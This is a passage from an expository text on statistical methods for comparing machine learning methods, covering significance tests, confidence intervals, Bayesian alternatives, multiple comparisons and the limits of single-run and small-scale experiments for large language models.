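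Pairing can make a comparison slightly less precise when runs are few. Five pairs provide only five differences for estimating the noise, while an unpaired comparison uses all ten scores. If the paired scores are uncorrelated, the paired 95% interval is typically about 20% wider than the unpaired one. The correlation has to exceed roughly 0.3 for pairing to narrow the interval.

### Using training logs to reduce the noise

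A training program usually records the loss and other statistics as it goes. If runs that look good early also tend to finish well, these records can explain part of the spread in final scores. Huang tested this idea on all 450 runs of the three image networks.

The method borrows from online experiments, where companies adjust for how users behaved before the experiment began. For a final accuracy Y and an early statistic X, such as the validation loss a third of the way through training, the adjusted score is

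adjusted Y = Y − θ(X − average X)

The coefficient θ describes how strongly Y changes with X. If X and Y have correlation c, the best θ reduces the variance by a fraction c². A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance and makes the confidence interval about 13% narrower.

Huang fitted θ separately for each method. The early loss may differ between two methods because one is better, so a single adjustment for both could remove part of the difference the researcher wants to measure. Fitting θ separately leaves the reported gap the same and changes only its confidence interval.

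With 50 runs of each network, adjusting for the early validation loss narrowed the interval in eight of nine comparisons, by 1.9% to 8.8%. The largest improvement, from ±0.158 to ±0.144 points, is equivalent to about ten extra runs of each network. With only ten runs of each, the adjustment widened the interval in all nine comparisons, by up to 12.4%, because θ was too uncertain. When Huang compared networks with themselves, the adjusted intervals wrongly excluded zero 5.2% of the time on average, and as high as 7.1% of the time for one combination.

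Searching the logs for a better statistic usually increased the variance. Each combination had between 672 and 1,719 candidates in its logs, and choosing the one most correlated with final accuracy increased the variance in six of nine cases, by up to 41%. Huang then divided the candidates into five families, such as gradient sizes and training losses, which gave 45 cases. In hindsight, some statistic would have reduced the variance in 44 of them. But when Huang chose the statistic using some of the runs and applied it to the others, the variance increased in 39 cases.

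The adjustment is therefore of little use to researchers with five or ten runs, who most need the extra precision. Those with dozens of runs can gain a little by choosing one statistic in advance and reporting both the adjusted and unadjusted intervals. Validation statistics are unsuitable if validation scores were also used to choose which checkpoint to report, because the statistics would then have influenced the result they are meant to adjust.

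## Statistical tests for the difference between two methods

A test can account only for variation present in the scores, so the choice of test depends on which parts of the experiment the researcher repeated. McNemar's test needs just one run of each method, but its result applies only to the two trained models. Comparing the methods themselves requires scores from several runs, data splits or datasets.

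### Several independent runs

In the earlier table, five runs of each method on the same 1,000 images gave averages of 91.6% for A and 91.3% for B. Welch's t-test divides the gap by its standard error:

t = (average A − average B)/√(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

Here s is the standard deviation between runs and n is the number of runs, so t is 0.3/0.23, or 1.3. The researcher compares this value with the t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution because five scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. To be significant at the 5% level, t therefore has to exceed 2.31 instead of the 1.96 that a normal distribution would require. Two equally good methods would produce a t of at least 1.3 in either direction 22% of the time (p = 0.22). Unlike Student's t-test, Welch's version does not assume that both methods vary equally between runs, so it is a safe default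 when one of them may be less stable.

A permutation test doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve. If the method made no difference, the labels "A" and "B" on the ten scores would be arbitrary. There are 252 ways to divide ten scores into two groups of five, and 62 of them give a gap of at least 0.3 points in either direction, so p is 62/252, or 0.25. With three runs of each method there are only 20 divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, and the test can't reach the 5% threshold however large the gap is.

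To compute a bootstrap interval, the researcher draws five scores with replacement from each method's five, calculates the gap, repeats this thousands of times and keeps the middle 95% of the gaps. This gives about −0.1 to 0.7, compared with −0.2 to 0.8 from Welch's test. The bootstrap interval is narrower because resampling so few scores underestimates their spread. If scores follow a bell curve, intervals computed this way would contain the true gap only about 88% of the time. The bootstrap is more useful with ten or more runs, and for measures whose uncertainty has no simple formula, such as the interquartile mean.

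### Why overlapping error bars are a poor test

Two methods can differ significantly even when their 95% error bars overlap, although many readers take overlap to mean that the methods do not differ. Suppose the two averages are independent and have the same standard error, s. Their error bars stop overlapping when the gap between the averages exceeds 2 × 1.96s, or about 3.9s. But the standard error of the gap is √2 × s, so the gap is significant once it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.8s. A gap between 2.8s and 3.9s is therefore significant even though the bars overlap.

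If the bars show one standard error, the opposite mistake is possible. They separate at a gap of 2s, where p is still 0.16.

Error bars are even less informative when both methods are tested on the same examples. In the earlier case with 10,000 images, the 95% intervals are 91.5% to 92.5% for A's network and 90.4% to 91.6% for B's. These intervals overlap, yet McNemar's test gave z = 4.1, because the two networks mostly fail on the same images. A chart of the paired difference with a confidence interval avoids these problems.

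### Repeated splits of one dataset

Suppose the researcher instead splits one collection of images at random ten times, each time using 90% for training and 10% for testing, and trains both methods on every split. A leads by 0.5 points on average, and the ten differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. An ordinary paired t-test gives a standard error of 0.19 points (0.6/√10) and p = 0.03.

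This p-value is too low because the ten differences are not independent. Any two of the training sets share about 90% of their images, so a quirk of the collection that favours A will favour it in most splits. Because the t-test treats every split as independent evidence, a researcher could make almost any gap significant by splitting the same images more times.

Dietterich measured how often five statistical tests detect a difference between equally accurate learning algorithms. The t-test on repeated random splits had such a high false positive rate that Dietterich advised never using it. A t-test on the ten folds of a cross-validation was the best at detecting real differences, but its false positive rate was somewhat too high. McNemar's test and a new test called 5×2 cross-validation had acceptable false positive rates.

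In the 5×2 test, the researcher splits the data in half five times, trains both methods on each half and tests them on the other, so the two training sets in each split share no examples. The test then divides one of the ten resulting differences between the methods by a standard deviation estimated from all ten. Dietterich recommended the test to anyone who can run each method ten times, because it is slightly more powerful than McNemar's test and measures the effect of changing the training set.

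The 5×2 test has two weaknesses. Each network learns from only half of the data, and the result depends on an arbitrary choice of which of the ten differences goes in the numerator of the test statistic. Alpaydin (1998), in *Combined 5x2cv F-Test for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, noticed the second weakness and proposed a version that combines all ten differences. In simulations, this version had fewer false positives and more power than the original.

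The most common remedy today keeps the ordinary t-test and widens its standard error. It comes from Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, and follows from the earlier formulas for correlated runs. For J differences in which every pair has correlation r, those formulas give

true variance of the average ≈ observed variance × (1/J + r/(1 − r))

The ordinary test uses 1/J alone. Nadeau and Bengio proved that no unbiased estimate of r exists, so they suggested setting it to the share of the data used for testing. The bracket then becomes

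1/J + n_test/n_train

For ten 90/10 splits, this is 0.1 + 0.111 instead of 0.1, which makes the standard error 1.45 times as large. In the example, it rises from 0.19 to 0.28 points, and p rises from 0.03 to 0.10. The correction also limits how much more splits can reduce the standard error. With a hundred splits and the same spread, the ordinary standard error would fall to 0.06 points, but the corrected one would fall only to 0.21.

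The value of r is a rule of thumb, since the real correlation depends on the methods and the data. Nadeau and Bengio designed the correction for random splits, but researchers now routinely apply it to cross-validation too.

### Comparisons across many datasets

Showing that method A is generally better than method B requires results from several datasets, and the sample size is the number of datasets. More runs or test examples make each dataset's result more reliable but don't increase the sample size.

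Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, gives three reasons against using a t-test on two methods' differences in accuracy across datasets. One point of accuracy may mean something different on an easy task than on a hard one. With fewer than about 30 datasets, the test requires the differences to be normally distributed, which cannot be checked reliably in such a small sample. One dataset with an extreme result can also dominate the average.

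The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses only the order of the differences. Demšar illustrates it with a decision-tree program on 14 datasets, with and without tuning of one setting. The researcher ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction, so the smallest gets rank 1 and the largest rank 14. The largest gain, 0.063 in AUROC, therefore counts only slightly more than the next largest, 0.047. The ranks add up to 93 for the datasets where tuning helped and 12 for those where it hurt, with the ranks of ties split equally between the two sums. For 14 datasets, a difference is significant at the 5% level if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so the effect of tuning was significant.

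This test is of little use to most neural network papers, which typically use three to five datasets, according to Bouthillier and colleagues. Even if A wins on all five, the two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵, or about 0.06. For so few datasets, Bouthillier and colleagues point to Dror and colleagues' proposal to require an improvement on every dataset, with a correction for the number of tests.

For more than two methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks all methods on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Follow-up tests can then show which pairs differ. Comparing average ranks has the drawback that adding a method can change the conclusion about two others, because it changes their ranks.

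Both rank tests treat each dataset's result as exact. A lead of 0.5 points counts the same whether its uncertainty is 0.1 or 2 points. Dietterich had already called this an open problem in 1998.

### The dispute over significance tests

*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) argues that machine learning should abandon significance tests. Researchers want to know how probable it is that one method is better than another, and a p-value is not that probability. Two methods are almost never exactly equal, so with enough data nearly every comparison becomes significant. In one of the paper's examples, a gap of 0.2 points was significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.048).

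A non-significant result is just as easy to misread, because similar p-values can come from very different data. Two other comparisons had p-values of 0.62 and 0.60. On one dataset, nearly all the measured differences were below one point, which suggests that the methods were practically equal. On the other, the differences were much more scattered, so it was unclear whether one method was better.

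It is also a mistake to conclude that one method is better than another because only the first has a significant lead over a baseline. If A leads the baseline by 1.0 points and C leads it by 0.8, each with a standard error of 0.46, only A's lead is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.03 for A and p = 0.08 for C), even though the two leads differ by just 0.2 points.

Benavoli and colleagues propose a Bayesian analysis instead. Researchers start with a prior, which describes how plausible they consider each possible gap before seeing the scores, and update it with the scores to get a posterior distribution. They also choose a region of practical equivalence, a range of gaps too small to matter. For accuracy, Benavoli and colleagues suggest one percentage point in either direction.

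With a flat prior, which treats all gaps as equally likely, the posterior for repeated splits is centred on the corrected t-test's estimate and has a width equal to its standard error. In the example of ten splits, these are 0.5 and 0.28 points. The probability that A is better is about 95%, and so is the probability that the gap is smaller than one point. A is therefore probably better, but by less than the one point defined here as a difference that matters. If differences above 0.2 points mattered, the probability that A leads by enough to matter would be 85%.

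They applied both approaches to five older classifiers on 54 datasets, which makes 540 comparisons. The Bayesian analysis reached a verdict when one outcome had a probability above 95%:

| Corrected t-test | Practically different | Practically equal | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant (199) | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant (341) | 0 | 74 | 267 |

More than three quarters of the non-significant results were undecided, so it would be wrong to read them as ties. The 74 cases of practical equality make the method look more decisive than it usually is, because 40 come from one pair, a decision-tree program and a slightly modified version of it. For the other nine pairs, the analysis found practical equality in only 12% of the non-significant cases.

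Much of the benefit comes from the region of practical equivalence rather than from Bayesian statistics. A researcher who rejects the Bayesian approach can reach similar conclusions with the equivalence tests that Knopov and Shvai describe. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian and frequentist numbers are the same under the flat prior, but defend their approach because its probabilities have a direct meaning. That meaning depends on the prior, however. A flat prior treats a 20-point improvement as just as plausible as a half-point one. Most real improvements are small, so this prior will tend to make large observed gaps look more trustworthy than they are.

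The Bayesian approach has a clearer advantage across datasets. A hierarchical model gives each dataset its own true gap, drawn from a common distribution, and pulls noisy results towards the rest. It therefore accounts for the uncertainty that rank tests ignore. The table compares it with the Wilcoxon test and with a Bayesian version of that test. AODE is a method related to naive Bayes, and J48 is the decision-tree program. The percentages are the probabilities that an outcome would be the most common one on new datasets:

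| Comparison | Wilcoxon p-value | Bayesian rank test | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AODE and naive Bayes | below 0.001 | AODE better 90%, equal 10% | AODE better 72%, equal 28% |
| AODE and J48 | 0.077 | AODE better 91%, equal 3% | AODE better 46%, equal 51% |
| J48 and its modified version | below 0.001 | equal 100% | equal 100% |

The last pair differs by a negligible amount but very consistently, so the Wilcoxon test gives a tiny p-value. The two Bayesian methods give different answers for AODE and J48 because the results on individual datasets were uncertain, and only the hierarchical model accounts for this uncertainty.

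### The probability of outperforming

Bouthillier and colleagues keep the idea of a significance test but add a requirement that the difference be large enough to matter. Their rule has four steps:

1. Train both methods in pairs of runs, with a new data split and new seeds for each pair.
2. Calculate the share of pairs in which A scores higher. This estimates the probability that A would beat B in a random run.
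3. Redraw the pairs with replacement many times to get a 95% confidence interval for that share.
4. Conclude that A is better only if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

They recommend 29 pairs. If A wins 20 of them, its share is 0.69 and the interval runs from 0.52 to 0.86, so A passes. With 19 wins, the lower end falls to 0.48 and A fails. A's share can be below 0.75 as long as the interval includes values that high. In the table of five runs, A wins four of the five pairs, but the interval runs from 0.4 to 1.0, so the result is inconclusive.

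The figure of 29 comes from a formula for achieving 95% power with the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every run of A with every run of B. Counting wins only within pairs is less efficient. If A's true probability of winning a pair is 0.75, it will win at least 20 of 29 pairs about 83% of the time.

To compare their rule with common practice, they simulated methods with the means and variances measured on their five tasks, with 50 splits for each average:

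| Criterion | False positives | Missed improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between single runs | about 10% | about 75% |
| Gap between averages | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming | about 5% | about 30% |

Averaging 50 runs missed more improvements in the simulation than using a single run, because both were held to the same fixed threshold. A gap counted as an improvement only if it exceeded about two standard deviations, the typical size of a published gain. A single run sometimes exceeds that threshold by luck, but an average almost never does unless the true gap is that large. The result is therefore a reason to avoid fixed thresholds, not averaging. As Bouthillier and colleagues point out, a t-test on the same 50 runs adjusts its threshold to the noise.

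They chose 0.75 because it separated noise from published improvements on their tasks. For independent scores that follow a bell curve, it corresponds to a difference in average score of about one standard deviation of the scores across runs. "Large enough to matter" therefore means large compared with the noise, not necessarily useful. A method with very stable training could pass with a gap of 0.05 points, while a worthwhile gain on a noisy task could fail.

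The rule can also lead to a different choice than a comparison of averages. In the experiments by Eve and colleagues, it would tend to select XLM-RoBERTa, which scored higher on most single splits, even though BERT had the higher average.

### When both seeds and test examples vary

The Welch interval of −0.2 to 0.8 points covers only training noise. To include the choice of test images as well, the researcher has to treat the experiment as a crossed design, in which every run meets every image. With k runs of each method and n images, the formula is like Reveron-Fonseca's for agents and maps, without the evaluation term:

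variance of the gap = run/k + image/n + (run × image)/(kn)

Here the image term represents how much images differ in favouring one method.

The earlier numbers are enough for a rough calculation. For one pair of runs, the difference on a single image had a variance of 0.060. The scores of A and B varied between runs with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.37 points. If the runs were equally good and differed only in which hard images they got right, as Jordan found for well-trained classifiers, that spread corresponds to a run × image term of 0.026. The remaining 0.034 belongs to the images. The standard error of the gap is then √(0.034/1,000 + 0.026/5,000), or 0.63 points, almost three times the 0.23 from the seeds alone:

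| Sources of variation covered | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|
| Seeds | −0.2 to 0.8 |
| Seeds and test images | −0.9 to 1.5 |

With a hundred runs of each method, the interval for seeds alone would shrink to about ±0.1 points, but the interval for both sources would still be about ±1.1 points.

A confidence interval over test examples from one pair of runs accounts for random variation in those runs' results on individual images, but not for random differences in the overall quality of a run, such as those Jordan found between seeds of BERT-large.

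Dietterich described a crossed design for large datasets. The researcher sets aside one test set, divides the remaining data into several training sets that share no examples, and trains both methods on each. An analysis of variance then separates the effects of the method, the training set and the test example, and checks whether the effect of the method is larger than the other two would produce by chance. A simpler option is a bootstrap that resamples runs and test examples together, using the same drawn examples for both methods. The resulting interval tends to be slightly too wide, because the bootstrap counts the random variation specific to each combination of run and test example more than once.

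Even a crossed design accounts only for the sources of variation it includes. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) retrained two methods for finding relations between the people, places and other things named in a document. They compared how much better each method did on relations within one sentence than on relations across sentences. With the original labels, this advantage was 3.1 points larger for one method, and the 95% interval excluded zero. When they corrected the labels and kept every prediction the same, the difference became −0.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 0.9. The corrected labels removed the difference but did not reliably reverse it. Adding seeds or documents with the original labels would not have exposed the problem.

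### Many comparisons at once

A researcher who compares five methods in pairs makes ten comparisons. If all five are equally good and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.005, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5% but makes real differences harder to detect. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is less strict. The researcher sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Demšar found that between 1999 and 2003 only a few papers a year at a leading machine learning conference used the Bonferroni correction, despite repeated warnings.

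Benavoli and colleagues object that the correction for multiple comparisons depends on which comparisons the analyst plans to make. Someone who compares naive Bayes with four other methods uses a threshold of 0.0125, while someone who compares all five with one another uses 0.005, so the same data can lead to different conclusions. This is inconvenient, but the second analyst also has more chances to make a false discovery. Deciding on the comparisons before seeing the results removes most of the arbitrariness. The remedy Benavoli and colleagues propose, the region of practical equivalence, reduces false alarms because tiny gaps no longer count as differences. It does not adjust for the number of comparisons, and they leave a hierarchical model of several methods to future work.

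In a competition with hundreds of entries, any correction for multiple comparisons makes the tests so strict that they can rarely separate the leaders. Bouthillier and colleagues accept that the choice of a winner is then partly arbitrary. They recommend that tables highlight every method that is not significantly different from the best one, rather than putting only the highest score in bold.

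## Comparisons that can afford only one full-size run

Comparing methods takes several runs of each, because the variation between runs can't be measured from just one. Developers of large language models often cannot afford the extra runs. Training a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens costs about $100,000, according to *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), and the largest models cost far more.

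A researcher with only one training run can still calculate an error bar by sampling more answers from the trained model, but that error bar leaves out the variation between training runs. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), resampling one model's answers typically moved its score by about 0.6 points, while three training runs of the same method scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on a mathematics test.

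### Repeating smaller models

One substitute for repeating a full-size run is to train a small version of the model many times and assume that the large one varies about as much. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a public set of such runs. It adds nine runs to the existing one for each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run's random seed determined the initial weights and how the program shuffled and packed the training text.

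Accuracy was mostly consistent between seeds, except in two of the ten runs at 410 million weights, where the training loss spiked and performance dropped suddenly. However, the models often gave different answers. Two runs of the same size typically scored about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

None of the 40 smaller runs failed like this, so a researcher who had repeated only the smaller models would have had no warning. Two failures in ten runs also give only a rough estimate of the true failure rate, with a 95% Wilson interval of 6% to 51%. Van der Wal and colleagues could recognise the failed runs from statistics of the models' weights, using patterns learned from smaller models, but only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

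The ordinary spread between runs may be easier to extrapolate than rare failures, since it stayed below 2% of the average FID at every size of Dufour and colleagues' image generators. There is little evidence from larger language models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether models learn better from text after training on artificial strings of brackets. In its main comparison at 3 billion weights, the overall gain was similar with all three seeds, but verbatim recall improved with two seeds and got slightly worse with the third. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeated similar experiments three times on smaller models in several languages. The gains in English were mostly consistent, but in some other cases the same set-up helped in one run and hurt in another.

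### Small-scale results that do not carry over

Even when noise is negligible, the best method for small models may not be the best for large ones. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, point out that small runs alone cannot establish whether a result holds at a larger size.

Some gains shrink as models grow, like those of the new optimizers discussed earlier. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), starting from smaller random weights lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 100 million weights, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. The paper traces the decline to two parts of the architecture and reports that removing them restored the gain.

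Small experiments can also hide a real improvement. Allen-Zhu studied Canon layers, which mix each token's internal representation with those of the three tokens before it. In the earlier experiments, which trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, changing the seed could move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points, and the gain from Canon layers was generally too small to detect. With one to two trillion tokens, the gain was 0.8 to 1.5 points on an average of 13 benchmarks. The later experiments also used better training text, so it is unclear whether the gain became detectable because of the amount of text or its quality.

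Poor tuning is another reason why small experiments mislead. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried random hyperparameter settings on models of different sizes. The share of settings that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million weights to 28.1% at 134 million. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of weights p and the amount of training data d:

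loss = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The results followed no visible law with 4 settings per size, a visible but imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. This much tuning is practical because a single run with a billion weights takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

Extrapolating far beyond the data remains unreliable. Laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes agreed near those sizes but gave very different values of E. This mattered when *Small-Scale Experiments* compared two placements of a Transformer's normalisation layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range. Pre-norm, today's usual choice, did better at every size in the range tested. With a separate E for each design, the fitted laws predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm, but with a shared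 E they predicted that pre-norm would stay ahead. The paper favours pre-norm, partly because post-norm was harder to tune. The field already knew the answer, so this is a weaker test of the approach than a correct prediction about a new design would be.

The approach also assumes that the training data stay the same. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that small models trained at standard learning rates ranked datasets only roughly as large models did, with a rank correlation below 0.75. Training the small models at much lower learning rates raised the correlation above 0.92.

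### Choosing benchmarks by signal and noise

A developer who has to rely on small models can at least choose benchmarks on which they give useful results. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, proposed a measure for this:

signal = (highest score − lowest score)/average score, across different models

noise = standard deviation/average score, across the last checkpoints of one run

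In an invented example, four small models trained on different datasets score 40, 42, 43 and 45. The signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores divided by the average score, 5/42.5, or 0.118. The last five checkpoints of the third model score 42.6, 43.4, 42.2, 43.8 and 43.0. The noise is the standard deviation of these five scores divided by their average, 0.63/43, or 0.015. The signal-to-noise ratio is 0.118/0.015, or about 8.

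Signal and noise both matter. CommonsenseQA and MMLU had almost the same signal (0.056 and 0.054), but the noise was 0.01 on CommonsenseQA and 0.004 on MMLU, so their signal-to-noise ratios were about 6 and 14.

Heineman and colleagues tested the signal-to-noise ratio with models trained on 25 datasets. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave better small models, with 60 to 750 million weights, also gave better models with a billion weights. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which it did, and guessing would give 50%. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal or noise alone predicted it poorly.

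The correlation is probably a little too high, because Heineman and colleagues chose their definition of signal from more than 20 candidates based on how well it predicted decision accuracy. Several others did nearly as well, so the main finding does not depend on this choice. A benchmark with a high signal-to-noise ratio may still be unable to separate two similar models. On MMLU, 25 scores span a range of 0.054, so neighboring scores differ on average by only about 0.002, which is half the noise.

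### Late checkpoints are not separate runs

Heineman and colleagues measured noise between checkpoints because it requires no extra training. To check whether it tracks noise between runs, they trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order).

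This makes checkpoint noise useful for comparing benchmarks, but it is not an error bar for a method. The correlation would be just as high if the spread between runs were three times the spread between checkpoints. A checkpoint's score can be written as

score = method's average + this run's deviation + checkpoint fluctuation

Late checkpoints of one run share their initial weights and nearly all their training history, and a low learning rate keeps them close together. They therefore all differ from the average run by almost the same amount, and their standard deviation barely reflects that difference. If a run goes wrong halfway through training, its late checkpoints can all perform badly and still vary very little.

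Averaging late checkpoints still removes the last term, which can be large. In Allen-Zhu's larger runs, MMLU accuracy moved by 2 to 3 points from one checkpoint to the next, so a gap between two final scores could depend on where training stopped. When Heineman and colleagues averaged the scores of the last checkpoints at both sizes, decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. On individual benchmarks, the change was usually less than one point, and on a few it was slightly negative.

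### Continuous measures

A small model may solve almost none of the problems in a difficult test, so its accuracy reveals little. The probability it gives to the correct answer can still improve. Bits per byte measures this by taking the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability and dividing it by the length of the answer in bytes, so lower is better. The table compares it with ordinary scores such as accuracy. The ratios are for models with a billion weights, and decision accuracy is for predicting their ranking from models with 150 million:

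| Benchmark | Ratio, ordinary score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, ordinary score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

The improvement is largest in mathematics, where ordinary scores did no better than guessing. But Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy using the same measure at both sizes. The 90% therefore describes how well small models predict which large model will give correct solutions a higher probability, not which one will solve more problems. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) makes a similar objection to continuous measures in general.

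The loss on ordinary text is often even more stable. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights separately on three samples of text, and the loss had a standard deviation of only 0.0002 to 0.003, depending on the settings. But the link between the loss and performance on tasks is weaker. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that task performance followed a simple trend with the loss in only 39% of the cases they reviewed.

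### Transferring hyperparameters from small models

Tuning a full-size model directly usually takes too much compute, so a comparison can be biased even if noise is small. Developers often find the best learning rate on a narrow network and calculate the rate for a wide one from it. The best-known rule for this calculation is maximal update parametrisation, or muP.

Each output of a layer is a sum over its inputs, so a wider layer adds up more terms. Many of these terms cancel at the start of training because the weights are random. The effects of the updates mostly add up, however, because training calculates the updates from the same inputs. At a fixed learning rate, one step therefore changes the outputs of a wide layer more than those of a narrow one. With the optimizer Adam, muP compensates by making the learning rate of the hidden layers inversely proportional to their width. If 0.004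 is best for a width of 256, the rule gives 0.0005 for a width of 2,048.

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* that this reasoning holds only briefly at the start of language-model training. After that, the same relative change in the weights had about the same effect at both widths they compared, so the wider network no longer needed smaller steps.

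In practice, muP works well if the developer also adjusts weight decay. Later in training, learning rate and weight decay act mainly through their product, so dividing the learning rate by eight and multiplying the weight decay by eight gives the wide network relative steps as large as the narrow one's. Kosson and colleagues found that the best learning rate transferred well with this adjustment and poorly without it on longer runs. They conclude that muP acts mainly as an extra warm-up, and they could largely replace it with a stronger ordinary warm-up. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that changing only the learning rate of the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, makes the standard set-up transfer almost as well as muP.

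Each method in a comparison needs a transfer rule that suits it. Qiu and colleagues found that a rule that works for AdamW can make Muon look worse at large sizes. Where the budget allows, training the full-size model at two or three learning rates around the predicted one is a useful check.

### What one run of each method can support

With one run of each method, a researcher can use a suitable paired test to support a claim that one trained model is better than the other on questions like those in the test set. To claim that the method itself is better, the researcher also needs an estimate of training noise from another source.

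*ReScraper* (2026), which compares ways of cleaning web pages for training, measured this noise only at its smallest model size, 400 million weights, and describes this as common practice. Five runs of each of two methods averaged 0.154 and 0.142 on its benchmark score, with standard deviations of 0.0039 and 0.0036. At that noise level, a gap between two single runs must exceed about 0.012 to be significant. The single runs in the paper's main results differ by 0.014, which is above this threshold. Applying the same threshold to larger models assumes that they are no noisier. If their standard deviations were twice as large, the threshold would be about 0.024, and a gap of 0.014 would not be significant.

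Single runs under several conditions can partly replace repeated seeds. Allen-Zhu trained Transformers with and without Canon layers in four combinations of model size and training length, at two learning rates each. The Canon version had the higher benchmark average in all eight pairs. If it were no better and the pairs were independent, there would be a 1 in 256 chance of this happening. The Canon version also encoded token positions differently, so the result supports the combined recipe rather than the layers alone. The result is limited to skills that the models had learned. No model reliably beat guessing on a simple question that required combining two facts, so even the comparison at 8 billion weights could not establish which architecture was better at it.

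Some experiments need only one training run. To measure how strongly a model memorises its training documents, a researcher can randomly choose which documents to include in training, then compare the model's loss on included and excluded ones. König and colleagues warn that the documents are not fully independent, since training on one changes the weights used for all the others. The approach also cannot compare two architectures or optimizers, because the whole run uses the same architecture and optimizer.
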